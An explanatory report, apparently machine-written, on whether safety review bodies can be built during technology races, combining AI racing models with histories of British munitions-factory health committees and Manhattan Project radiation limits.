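# Can safety review capacity be built during an intense technology race?

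## What a safety review body needs, and how a race works against it

A safety review body judges whether hazardous work may go ahead, and on what conditions. Its capacity consists of the trained people, measuring methods, access, authority and secure funding it needs to do this. Such bodies exist for reactors, vaccines, spacecraft and factories, and since 2023 governments have set up institutes that test AI models. Several of the historical bodies date from a war, an arms race or a crash programme, which is a project given exceptional money and priority so that it finishes as early as possible. People are again asking whether safety review capacity can be built under those conditions. A technology race is competition in which developers believe they stand to lose a lot by finishing after a rival.

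Sceptics hold that review built in a hurry is mostly for show. They can point to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) notes that the accord sets no penalties and leaves each company free to develop as fast as it likes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds limited evidence on how well such voluntary measures work in the long term, and warns that a company which delays a release for testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, and that officials who fear falling behind could come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

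The opposite view is that urgency brings money, talent and authority that peacetime never does. The standard example is the American atomic bomb programme. According to Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, an underfunded and badly run committee oversaw it for about three years. Once the government committed itself, spending rose from $15 million over those three years to $1.8 billion over the next three, and very able managers joined. This shows that urgency brings resources to a programme, but the money paid for building a bomb, so the example doesn't show whether a programme's reviewers get a share. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) also questions whether review must slow development much, treating this as an assumption that opponents of regulation have not justified.

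### Five requirements and a test

A review body needs people who understand the work well enough to find what is wrong with it. In a new field, the people who can judge the hazard are often the same people who can do the work, so the review body and the programme compete to hire them.

A safety review body needs instruments and procedures that measure a hazard, so that someone can compare the result with a limit. When a hazard is new, these usually don't exist yet. The Manhattan Project's health groups, for instance, had to protect workers from plutonium, which chemists had first isolated only in 1941.

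Access means being able to examine the site, the records and the product early enough for a finding to matter. Secrecy is the obvious obstacle, and a race gives managers a respectable reason for it. Authority ranges from a right to be heard to stop authority, the power to halt or forbid an operation. Formal power is an imperfect guide to actual influence, since managers may follow all of an adviser's advice, or know that a reviewer with stop authority will never dare to use it.

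The last requirement is protection from the programme's managers. Reviewers lack it if the people whose schedule they might delay also control their budget, jobs or promotions. Secure funding is the largest part of this protection, but reviewers are still exposed to pressure if their boss is responsible for meeting the deadline.

A body can have all five to some degree and still achieve nothing, so its effectiveness needs a separate test. A body is effective if it changed decisions the programme would otherwise have made or measurably reduced harm, and symbolic if it exists and reports but did neither. The number of staff, meetings or reports is no evidence either way. The test is hard to apply because it requires estimating what would have happened without the body. The best evidence is a plan recorded before the review and a different plan after it, or a change in the trend of injury or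 exposure figures when the body acts that has no other good explanation. Both kinds of evidence can mislead. Engineers who expect a review may fix a design before anyone asks, which leaves no trace, and a body may get credit for an improvement that would have happened anyway.

### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, though the model fits any technology where finishing first brings a large advantage. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety precautions *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Its score is *c* − *s*, so each increase in *s* lowers its score by the same amount, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s*, using the winner's own *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster that hits every team. A team values its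 own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In a race between two teams that know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by *D* and wants to be as safe as possible, but more caution reduces its lead. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the other team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − *D*, which would also be its expected payoff. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. The other team is no better off overtaking as long as *s* − *D* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which rearranges to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, which is *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is larger than 1.

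With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader therefore chooses a safety level of 0.2. The laggard could win by choosing safety just under 0.1, but its payoff would also be just under 0.1, and it gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 by losing. So the leader wins, and the chance of disaster is 0.8. Without a rival, the same team would have chosen complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues did not put a reviewer into the model, but their payoffs are enough to work out what one would do.

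| What the reviewer does | Who wins | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Leader | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Sets a minimum of 0.3 for both teams | Leader | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Sets a minimum of 0.3 for the leader only | Laggard | just under 0.2 | just over 0.8 |
| Halves the speed cost of safety for both teams | Leader | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A minimum for both teams lets the leader choose more safety because it limits how far the laggard can cut its own. A laggard that may not go below 0.3 cannot overtake a leader at 0.4, so the leader can safely choose 0.4. More generally, the leader can choose the minimum plus *D*, whenever that is more than *D*/*e*. Even a minimum of 0.15, which the leader already exceeds, would raise the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.25. If the minimum applies only to the leader, the laggard gets almost 0.2 by overtaking and only 0.15 by staying behind, so it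 overtakes, and the world is slightly worse off than with no reviewer. This model therefore supports companies' frequent complaint that a rule binding only them lets a less careful competitor win.

Better safety methods help for a different reason. If they halve the amount that safety takes off a team's score, so that the score is *c* − *s*/2, the laggard has to drop twice as far below the leader's safety to get ahead, and the leader's safety doubles. Lower enmity has the same effect. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) show in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that a pledge to give away part of the prize lowers the effective enmity. In the example, a pledge to give half the prize to causes that every team values as highly as its own gain would also bring the leader's safety to 0.4.

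### What the simple model leaves out

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more safety always means less speed, so a minimum level of safety also limits speed. In Gan's model, companies can increase both, because they divide their computing power among customers, safety research and research into stronger models. When a rule raises every company's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, three racing companies take computing power from their customers and also raise the share for capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it falls to 4.1 percent. The initial 75 percent risk is an assumption of the scenario, not a forecast, and the model leaves income from customers out of the companies' payoffs, so they can neglect customers more easily than real companies could. Still, the comparison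 suggests that a reviewer who can demand more safety work but has no control over speed will get only part of the benefit.

Lowering the cost of safety runs into a similar problem, which Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes as risk compensation, the tendency to take more risk once an activity becomes safer. Drivers with seatbelts offset some of the safety gain by taking more risk, and competing developers may offset all of it unless they are already working at the limit of what they can achieve. In Gan's model, labs offset 26 to 34 percent of the gain when safety research becomes more productive. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, find that subsidizing only one developer's computing power can also make things worse if the subsidy is small, but makes a disaster very unlikely if the subsidy is large enough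 to put rivals out of contention.

Other models are more favorable to safety review. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) includes the firms that build products on an AI model and bear costs when it is unsafe. These firms will pay more for a safer model, and competition among them generally raises the developer's spending on safety. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can adjust their speed continuously and respond to each other. The firms race when the risk of a shared disaster is low, but when it is high, mutual restraint is an equilibrium and racing by both no longer is. If this holds for real firms, even a reviewer with no power could slow a race by convincing both sides that the danger is larger than they thought.

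It is less clear whether a reviewer should publish what it learns about a team's capability. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent if nobody knows anyone's capability, even their own, and 67 percent if they do. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, used a model in which luck also helps decide the winner. They found that public knowledge of everyone's capability is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead almost decides the race. Otherwise it reduces the danger, because rivals who learn they are far apart compete less. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a while. For most races,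 then, the later models support openness over each side knowing only its own capability.

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found evidence in biology that racing lowers the quality of research. It used a public archive of protein structures with objective scores for how well each one was executed. Researchers finished structures at the 90th percentile of scientific promise more than two months faster than those at the 10th, and the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. The pattern was weaker among publicly funded groups, which had less interest in publishing first, and this suggests that competition is the cause. In a survey experiment, researchers who believed that a project was very competitive also planned fewer quality checks. Later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality, at an estimated cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion, but later work can't repair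 a worker's radiation injury in the same way.

### Races that were not there

In these models, all the pressure on a team comes from what it believes about its rival. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a race in pairs, where a safe move advanced a player one step and an unsafe move one and a half. The results supported neither of their preregistered hypotheses, which concerned the size of the risk and people's willingness to take risks. The best predictor of an unsafe move was the opponent having just made one. Being behind also seemed to matter, though the statistical support for that is weaker than the title implies, and both findings are exploratory.

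Developers in a real race often do not know what their rivals have done. Scientists pressed for an American atomic bomb because they feared a German one, and Albert Einstein signed the August 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt. Germany decided against a full-scale bomb programme in June 1942, six months before the first chain reaction in Chicago. The Americans did not know this, and their project continued even after Germany surrendered. Einstein later expressed regret, and Emery-Xu and colleagues quote him as saying that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known that the Germans would fail. In the late 1950s, American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. A 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four, compared with about forty American missiles.

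In the worked example, a team that wrongly believes it has a rival 0.1 behind chooses a safety level of 0.2 when it could have chosen 1, so its mistake creates the entire 0.8 chance of disaster. Competitors can also underestimate a rival, as American officials did when they expected the Soviet Union to take about a decade to build its first atomic bomb. It took four years. Managers act on what they believe, so an imaginary race puts as much pressure on a safety reviewer as a real one. A review body could meet all five requirements and still be unable to check the claim that there is no time to wait.

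### The choice of cases and its limits

The six historical cases are British munitions factories in the First World War, the Manhattan Project, the Soviet plutonium plant, the American committee on reactor safety, NASA after the Apollo 1 fire, and vaccine review in 1955 and 2020. In each case, the people in charge believed that delay would have serious consequences, an identifiable body was responsible for protecting health or safety, and enough records survive to trace at least a few of that body's decisions to a result. The report includes the AI bodies because they are the present-day case, though most of their results are still to come.

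The sample is small and selected. It excludes programmes that never set up a review body and bodies that left no papers, so it cannot show how often such attempts fail. Even six successes in a random sample of six would be compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 40 percent, and this sample is not random. The cases are not independent either, since three of the six come from the atomic programmes of the 1940s. They also involve different rivals, from an enemy army to a virus. Harm is easier to count for some hazards than for others, because an explosion kills on the day, while a cancer caused by radiation may take decades to appear and may never be firmly linked to its cause.

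A handful of cases can show that something is possible and how it came about. Ord recommends reading the history of the bomb as a traveller's account of a neighbouring country, "not as a map to one's destination", and gives reasons for caution that apply to most of these cases. Governments built the bomb as a weapon during a total war, whereas companies may well lead the development of new technologies such as AI.

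## Health and safety in British munitions factories, 1915–1918

By the spring of 1915 the British army was running short of shells. The government created a Ministry of Munitions under David Lloyd George and opened large new factories. The trade unions agreed to suspend rules that restricted output and not to stop work over any dispute until the war ended, so workers lost much of their power to refuse bad conditions just as the pressure on them grew. At one time skilled men commonly worked 90 hours a week.

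In mid-September 1915 Lloyd George appointed the Health of Munition Workers Committee "to consider and advise" on fatigue, hours and other matters affecting workers' health and efficiency. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hours, Fatigue, and Health in British Munition Factories* (1917), which reprints several of the committee's memoranda, lists eleven members and a secretary. They included doctors, factory inspectors from the Home Office (the interior ministry), the secretary of the Medical Research Committee and the Labour politician J. R. Clynes. Of the five things a review body needs, the committee had expert people and good access, since its members visited many factories and talked to managers, foremen and workers. It had no authority, because the Home Office held the legal powers, including the power to forbid Sunday work by women and by anyone under 18. By November the Home Office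 had granted about 80 exemptions at employers' request, usually with conditions.

The committee's first memorandum dealt with Sunday work. Most of the employers it consulted disliked the practice, which exhausted foremen, raised the wage bill and often led to absences on other days. After one large firm cut its normal week by 13 hours, its men took less time off and worked an average of 60 hours, up from 59½. Employers kept Sunday work anyway, either because demand for shells was heavy or because their workers wanted the double pay. The committee concluded that competition often made it hard for one employer to act alone, and that the government might have to restrict hours in every private factory under the ministry's control. Armstrong and colleagues' model also supports a minimum that binds everyone, but in this case the competitors were all British firms, so one government could impose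 it.

### Shorter hours and more shells

The committee wanted to know what length of working week would produce the most over months or even years. H. M. Vernon, a doctor who collected output figures for it, answered in August 1916. His best data came from women turning aluminum fuse bodies, the casings of the devices that set off a shell. They stood at lathes all day and put each piece through seven boring and cutting operations that needed constant attention. Of the nearly 200 women who did this work, Vernon included only the 100 who had reached full speed, which took about three weeks, and had done the job for at least 15 of the 24 weeks he studied. They were paid by the piece, which gave them a strong reason to work as fast as they could.

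In the six weeks before Christmas 1915, these women actually worked an average of 68.2 hours a week. The factory shortened the week from late January, and in the eight weeks from late February they averaged 59.7 hours a week. Output per hour rose by 23 percent. Weekly output, which Vernon calculated by multiplying hours worked by hourly output, rose by 8 percent.

Vernon considered two other explanations for the rise in hourly output. If the women had become more skilled, the newer ones should have improved most, but women with about six weeks' experience at the start and women with about five months' had hourly outputs within 1 percent of each other in both periods. Better machinery was not the reason either, because the factory kept the same tools, operations and alloy throughout the study and for four and a half months before it. Vernon also had something close to a controlled comparison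 from the previous summer, when 17 of the women worked between 52 and 63 hours a week for five weeks. In the last three of those weeks, they produced 18 percent more per hour than 14 women on the usual long hours. When both groups worked the same long hours, the difference disappeared.

The 8 percent is less secure than the 23 percent because Vernon's totals leave out illness. When averaging hours, he dropped any week in which a woman worked less than 45 hours because he assumed she had been ill. Such weeks rose from 4.1 percent of the total before Christmas to 12.4 percent in the spring, and full weeks of absence rose from 2.1 to 5.4 percent. With those weeks included, each woman on the books produced about as much in the spring as before Christmas, so the factory lost no output by giving the women eight and a half more hours off a week. Shorter hours probably did not cause the extra illness,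 because women who inspected fuses also missed more weeks after Christmas, while their hours were still about 75 a week.

The gains from shorter hours varied in other jobs. The men who did the heaviest work in Vernon's study "sized" fuse bodies, cutting screw threads by hand with a small flywheel. They gained as much as the women at the lathes. People who mostly watched a machine gained little.

| Workers and task | Weekly hours worked | Change in hourly output | Change in total output |
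|---|---|---|---|
| 100 women turning fuse bodies | 68.2, then 59.7 | +23% | +8% |
| 27 men sizing fuse bodies | 61.5, then 55.4 | +22% | +10% |
| 21 women milling a screw thread | 67.4, then 59.3 | +9% | −4% |
| 17 youths boring fuse caps | 75.6, then 59.4 | +8% | −15% |

The youths, aged 15 to 18, spent less than two seconds at a time changing the cap and then waited for the machine, so rest could not speed them up much. Vernon thought maximum output in their job required 70 hours a week or more. He found that when 23 men boring shells went from 48 hours a week to 60, their total output rose by a quarter in the three weeks he could measure. He warned that all his figures came from workers strong enough to have stayed, and that the best hours for peacetime would be considerably shorter.

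Shorter hours raised total output in heavy work, but managers needed a committee to tell them this, partly because the gain came late. In the first six weeks after Christmas, the men sizing fuse bodies worked about ten hours a week less than before and produced 9 percent less in total. Their output passed the old level only in the following two months. A manager under orders to produce more shells who tried the shorter week for a month would have had good reason to give it up.

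The ministry could easily accept this kind of evidence because the committee used output to measure health, and the ministry used it to measure success. The committee's memorandum on fatigue defined fatigue as a reduced capacity for work and recommended output as the most direct test of it. Vernon understood that the committee would not object to long hours if workers stayed healthy and efficient. Blayney (2019), in *Industrial fatigue and the productive body*, argues that this science was interested in workers only as parts of the machinery of production. That criticism is fair to Vernon's method, which would have justified a 70-hour week for teenagers, but a little harsh on the committee. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' summary, the committee's conclusions set a limit of 64 hours for light work and urged that boys under 16 work no more than 60.

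It is hard to say how far the committee itself reduced working hours. In November 1915 it noted that employers were already cutting back on Sunday work, and the managers of the fuse factory Vernon studied had themselves decided to shorten the week about seven months before his report on the effects appeared. The committee probably sped up a change that had already begun and gave managers a respectable reason for it. Its influence abroad is easier to trace. The day after the United States entered the war in April 1917, the American Council of National Defense asked for an edition of the committee's reports. By July the series included the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industrial Efficiency and Fatigue in British Munition Factories* (1917), with the committee's further findings that long overtime was unprofitable and that workers kept permanently on nights produced less than those who alternated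 between nights and days.

### TNT poisoning

Some of the workers who handled trinitrotoluene (TNT), the explosive in the shells, developed toxic jaundice, in which poison destroys the liver. A few developed aplastic anemia, a failure to make new blood cells. Protecting them required baths, changing rooms, ventilation and doctors, and whenever a doctor took a worker off TNT, someone else had to fill the place. Unlike Vernon's recommendations, these measures could not be presented to the ministry as a way to produce more shells.

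Thomas Legge, the government's medical inspector of factories, attended a post-mortem in February 1915 on a man who had been making TNT. By that summer he had found 46 cases of liver disease among munitions workers, two of them fatal. The government then made toxic jaundice a notifiable disease, which obliged doctors and employers to report cases to the Home Office. Officials could now track the number of cases, and members of Parliament could ask about it. According to Hansard (1916), the official record of Parliament, ministers confirmed in October 1916 that there had been 120 cases of toxic jaundice and 33 deaths from it in the first nine months of the year. TNT accounted for 95 of the cases and 28 of the deaths.

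Safeguards existed by then, but they did not always reach the people at risk. A few days earlier, a Home Office minister had explained the recent deaths of two women (also in Hansard, 1916). One was a government examiner whom the factory had left out of the usual precautions because of a misunderstanding about her position. The other worked at a factory whose full-time doctor was overworked and had not completed the periodic examinations. The minister added that the problem was new and that manufacturing processes were "constantly being modified", which made the hazards harder for doctors to study.

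Researchers at first suspected that TNT fumes and dust were poisoning workers. The Medical Research Committee, a state body that funded medical science, gave volunteers respirators and tested their urine for traces of TNT. According to The National Archives, the respirators made no noticeable difference, and the rubber pads hurt the volunteers' faces so much that many took them off. The researchers then investigated absorption through the skin. At one factory they found that cotton gloves gave very little protection, because sweat helped the powder pass through the cloth and it caked in the creases of the hands. They asked a worker known as B. M. to rub a pellet containing 20 percent TNT into his palms. He woke the next morning with a headache, nausea and abdominal pain, and a second trial two weeks later had the same result. According to Papers Past's *War-Time Poison*, Benjamin Moore, one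 of the researchers, later revealed that he and two colleagues had also deliberately poisoned themselves.

These trials showed that TNT could enter through the skin. They were weaker evidence that breathing it was harmless, because the volunteers did not keep their respirators on. The researchers planned another trial to help separate the two routes, in which people would wear respirators but leave their hands bare, but a fire and explosion wrecked the workshop first. The committee published its report at the end of 1917. The Spectator (1918) said that cleanliness and gloves could do much to prevent poisoning, although the cotton gloves had failed.

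Doctors could read about toxic jaundice before that report appeared. The Royal Society of Medicine's *The origin, symptoms, pathology, treatment, and prophylaxis of toxic jaundice* (1917) records a January 1917 discussion in which Legge spoke. Although Britain was at war and the hazard came from filling shells, specialists could debate it openly and politicians could quote the number of deaths.

### The fortnight rule and a factory that did without it

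The ministry issued rules for TNT factories based on what had worked best so far. In the factories that filled shells, workers alternated between two weeks on TNT and two weeks on other work. Each TNT job therefore needed two workers, which the ministry accepted even though it was short of labor. This is better evidence that health advice changed decisions than anything in the history of working hours.

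Enforcement was uneven. In Hansard's *TNT factories*, a member of Parliament complained that some factories no longer separated clean areas from dirty ones, so contaminated clothing mixed with the rest. Christopher Addison, answering for the ministry, promised to make every factory comply and asked for the names of the offenders, which suggests that he had no list of his own. The rules also let a woman stay on TNT for more than a fortnight in cases of "necessity". Hansard (1918) records that a woman died after a fortnight of continuous TNT work at a factory where rotation was impossible because the ministry had opened it before construction was finished.

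The fullest account by a factory doctor comes from Queen's Ferry, near Chester, where the government made TNT. *Some Medical Aspects of the Production of Explosives* (Crawford, 1920) describes a medical department that grew from one nurse to a staff of 25, for a factory with 6,000 to 7,000 workers at its busiest. The department had trouble hiring because military and civil hospitals took the best nurses and the factory's production jobs paid more than work as an assistant nurse. About 800 people worked with TNT at any one time. A nurse saw them daily, and a doctor inspected each of them every three weeks and moved anyone with early signs of poisoning to other work. The factory made more than 60,000 tons of TNT, and no one there died of TNT poisoning.

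Factories that made TNT were exempt from the fortnight rule, and Queen's Ferry never used it. Crawford considered the rule useless because rotation slowed output, exposed far more people to the poison and gave them a false sense of security. TNT left in their hair and underclothes could go on poisoning them during the weeks away. Crawford also disagreed with the Medical Research Committee about how TNT mainly entered the body, ranking inhaled fumes first and absorption through the skin second.

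The lack of deaths at Queen's Ferry is weaker evidence for inspection without rotation than it seems. Crawford describes five cases of toxic jaundice with severe liver damage, and all five patients recovered. Nationally, about one reported case in four was fatal, and at that rate all five would survive more than a fifth of the time by chance. People who make TNT also handle it differently from people who pack it into shells, so a routine that was safe at Queen's Ferry might not have been safe in a filling factory. Still, the factory shows that rotation was not essential everywhere, and the ministry had evidently come to doubt it too, because the filling factories gave it up in 1918.

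### How much the rules achieved

In May 1918 F. G. Kellaway, speaking for the ministry, told Parliament that prevention was becoming steadily more effective. He reported 86 cases and 23 deaths in the last quarter of 1916, and gave "comparison figures for 1917" of 29 cases and 4 deaths. He almost certainly meant the last quarter of 1917, not the whole year. The Home Office received reports of 430 cases and 111 deaths between the start of notification and the end of 1918, and about 206 of those cases and 56 of the deaths came in 1916. If the whole of 1917 had added only 29 cases and 4 deaths, about 195 cases and 51 deaths would have to fall in 1918, and Kellaway could hardly have claimed steady progress that May.

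Between the last quarter of 1916 and the last quarter of 1917, cases fell by two-thirds and deaths by more than four-fifths. This comparison overstates the ministry's progress because the last quarter of 1916 was unusually bad. In the first nine months of that year, TNT caused about 32 cases and 9 deaths a quarter. Compared with those figures, cases at the end of 1917 were only slightly lower, though deaths had fallen by more than half. A fairer comparison would account for the number of people exposed, which probably rose over the period, partly because rotation spread the work among more people.

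Several things changed in the same months, and nobody kept a group of factories on the old system for comparison. The ministry introduced rotation, medical inspection and stricter hygiene at about the same time, while engineers kept altering the processes. Doctors were also learning to recognize the early signs, which would help explain why deaths fell faster than cases. The workforce changed too, as susceptible people left TNT work or were too ill to return. The case for crediting part of the improvement to any one measure is weakest for rotation and strongest for inspection with prompt removal of affected workers, because both the filling factories and Queen's Ferry relied on it.

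Workers in aircraft factories also developed toxic jaundice, from a solvent in the "dope" that stiffened the fabric of the wings. *Parliament and the Profession* (1916) reports a minister's promise that non-poisonous dopes would soon end the danger, and by 1918 Kellaway could say that dope no longer caused the disease. Manufacturers could replace the solvent without changing the aircraft, but the ministry had no such substitute for TNT, so it had to manage the exposure of thousands of people.

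The official counts also miss a good deal of harm. They cover jaundice but not the stomach trouble, rashes and breathlessness that many TNT workers had. A doctor could also mistake ordinary jaundice for the toxic kind, or the reverse. Workers sometimes had reasons to hide their symptoms. When fainting was common at Queen's Ferry, the medical department began sending home for seven days any girl who fainted, and cases fell at once to less than one a week. Crawford took this as proof that girls had been fainting in sympathy with one another, but it is just as likely that some hid their symptoms to avoid losing a week's work.

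### Compensation and reassurance

Factory doctors also helped decide who received compensation, so they were protecting the employer's money as well as the workers' health. Crawford openly describes both as the department's purpose, and complains at length about exaggerated claims. Crawford also warns that a medical service that needlessly obstructs output "is a hindrance and will not be tolerated".

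Lily Moody worked with TNT at the Royal Arsenal in Woolwich. According to The National Archives' *Women's war work*, doctors signed her off work with "slight" poisoning in August 1917, and she returned less than three weeks later, against her will, she said. She was pregnant, and her baby was stillborn. She sought compensation for the loss of the child and for lasting disability and disfigurement. The ministry refused because its doctor held that her poisoning had been light and that the child had died of natural causes. Moody wrote to ministers accusing the Treasury of a policy of "DENY EVERYTHING". According to The National Archives' *Lily Moody, explosives worker, compensation for injury*, one civil servant privately thought her allegations about working conditions were probably true and worried that an educated woman might cause a scandal.

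Advertisements and government propaganda presented war work to women as independent and even elegant. At Queen's Ferry the medical staff assured newcomers that they were fit for the work and discouraged them from talking about their health. Some reassurance was reasonable, since there were rumors that the factory was secretly burying its dead. But officials were trying to recruit women for TNT work while still finding out how TNT poisoned people, and workers had no easy way to tell whether the reassurances were honest.

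### What outlived the war

Some of the gains also reached workers who had not been poisoned. The committee had pressed factories to open canteens, and Waldron's *Occupational health during the Second World War* cites evidence from the historian Jay Winter that death rates among some groups of manual workers fell during the First World War, mainly because they ate better, and that factory canteens played a significant part.

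The committee published its final report in 1918, and the government then set up a permanent successor, the Industrial Fatigue Research Board. According to the Medical Research Committee, the board was to study how hours and other working conditions produce fatigue, considering both industrial efficiency and workers' health. The board could start and fund investigations, but like the wartime committee it had no power to make employers act on the results. It later became the Industrial Health Research Board. One of its early reports re-examined Vernon's question by comparing munitions workers' output before and after their employers cut their hours.

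## Radiation safety in the Manhattan Project, 1942–1946

In the First World War, tired munitions workers produced less and TNT gave some of them jaundice, so doctors could often see the harm in time to act. Doctors on the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, rarely could, because cancers caused by radiation appear long after exposure. They knew of this delay from the women who had painted watch dials with luminous radium paint and licked their brushes to a point. Many of these women later developed a disease of the jawbone, and some developed bone cancer.

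Physicists were among the first to ask for protection from radiation. In the spring of 1942, scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago were preparing to build the first nuclear reactor. They knew that few early researchers on radioactivity had lived long. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Effects of Radiation* (2014), the laboratory's director, Arthur Compton, recalled that they began to wonder about "their own life expectancy".

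### Two medical organisations

Compton hired Robert Stone, a radiologist from the University of California, to run a Health Division that would protect the project's workers and the public. It grew to more than 200 people, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert S. Stone*, and covered biological research, clinical medicine and radiation safety at work. The division had expert staff but relied on the Army for money and permission to do its research.

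In the spring of 1943, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the Army, decided to create a separate Medical Section with authority over Stone's division. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Groves was frustrated with scientists whose efforts to define a still-abstract hazard threatened to slow the weapon. He chose Stafford Warren, a radiologist who had worked for the Eastman company in Rochester and understood industrial production. Warren also became Groves's personal physician, which gave him easier access to Groves than Stone had, but he reported to the officer responsible for the deadline.

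The Manhattan District (1946), the Army organisation that ran the project, wrote in its medical history that the section's purpose was to help the project progress by protecting the health of its employees. The section's industrial doctors worked by advising contractors, through the Army engineers at each site, on medical examinations and measurements, and by reviewing the results to see whether a process needed to change. Contractors were often less cooperative than the project's own staff.

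Stone and Warren clashed over military control, and over whether to concentrate on immediate wartime needs or on long-term research. Putting immediate needs first made practical sense because laboratories and a few plants were already using the hazardous materials when medical research on them started, so workers needed limits and instruments at once. The argument for long-term research was that radiation injury appears late, so a limit that looked safe in 1944 might prove deadly twenty years later.

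Warren's view of standards sharpened his disagreement with Stone. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Safety* (2014), Warren thought that "normal industrial practices were good enough" and that special standards should apply only after proof of prompt, clear-cut biological changes. This rule works for acid burns, but it can't protect workers from a cancer that takes twenty years to appear. Animal experiments that began in February 1944 changed the plutonium limit within about fifteen months, before the war ended, which also supports Stone's side.

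### A limit for plutonium

A tolerance dose was the amount of radiation that experts thought a worker could bear without injury. For X-rays and gamma rays, the project adopted the prewar American limit of 0.1 roentgen a day. A roentgen measures how strongly the rays ionize air. That limit allowed about 30 roentgens a year, roughly six times the present American limit for radiation workers. Other limits were based on weaker evidence. For uranium dust, the project used the Public Health Service's limit for lead because no conclusive data on uranium existed. The Manhattan District called its tolerance values arbitrary and said it revised them as new research came in.

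Plutonium had no prewar safety limit for the project to adopt. In January 1944 Glenn Seaborg, one of its discoverers, warned Stone that even a very small amount might be very harmful if it settled permanently in the body. Seaborg also gave up about 10 milligrams of the first half gram of plutonium so that Joseph Hamilton, a researcher at Berkeley, could study it in animals.

The Manhattan Project derived its provisional limit for plutonium in the body from an earlier limit for radium, according to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which President Clinton appointed in 1994. Shortly before the war, a group of experts had studied the dial painters and agreed that a worker could safely carry 0.1 microgram of radium in the body. Their chairman, Robley Evans, said they would accept this level for their own wives or daughters. Manhattan Project scientists then compared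 the energy of the radiation from the two elements and set the plutonium limit at 5 micrograms, which treated plutonium as one-fiftieth as dangerous as the same weight of radium.

The animal experiments showed that this comparison was too optimistic. Radium seemed to settle in the mineral part of bone, but plutonium settled in the part where bone grows. In May 1945 Wright Langham, who led the Los Alamos bomb laboratory's work on plutonium in the body, supported an operating limit of 1 microgram, and the project kept to it for the next four years.

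| Period | Plutonium allowed in the body | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 to spring 1945 | 5 micrograms | Energy of plutonium's radiation compared with radium's |
| Spring 1945 to September 1949 | 1 microgram | Where plutonium settled in animals' bones |
| September 1949, proposed | 0.1 microgram | Animal tests in which plutonium was up to 15 times as toxic as radium |
| From January 1950 | 0.5 microgram | The same factor of 15, adjusted for how long the body retains each element |

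American, British and Canadian experts proposed the limit of 0.1 microgram of plutonium at a conference at Chalk River in Canada. The number follows from the radium limit of 0.1 microgram, which has a radioactivity of 0.1 microcurie. If plutonium is 15 times as toxic as radium for the same radioactivity, its limit should be about 0.007 microcurie, the radioactivity of roughly 0.1 microgram of plutonium.

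In January 1950 Langham wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the project, asking for a delay. He warned that the new limit could drastically reduce productivity at Los Alamos and add millions of dollars to the cost of its new buildings. He also raised scientific objections, including the difference between a single large dose and a small one over many years. Four days later he and four other experts met in Washington, and the Commission's medical director authorised a limit of 0.5 microgram. They kept no minutes. This limit was still in use when ACHRE reported in 1995, so it may well have been sensible, but the cost of the stricter limit clearly helped bring about the meeting.

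### Measuring what a worker had absorbed

A limit on plutonium in the body was of little use until someone could measure the amount there. In August 1944, a glass vial that Don Mastick, a 23-year-old chemist at Los Alamos, was holding burst and sprayed plutonium solution into his mouth. Louis Hempelmann, the laboratory's health director, pumped Mastick's stomach and told him to recover the valuable plutonium from the contents. Hempelmann could not tell how much was still in Mastick's body and immediately pressed the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, to authorise research on the problem.

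The laboratory had a working urine test for plutonium by March 1945. The test had to be sensitive. According to Hempelmann, Richmond and Voelz (1973), in *A Twenty-Seven Year Study of Selected Los Alamos Plutonium Workers*, animal data suggested that a person carrying 1 microgram of plutonium would excrete only one part in 20,000 of it per day, enough for about 7 counts a minute on the laboratory's instrument. The first samples gave hundreds of counts. The readings fell steeply when staff found a cleaner way to collect the urine, because much of the plutonium had been contamination from outside the body. Several men were still near or above the limit.

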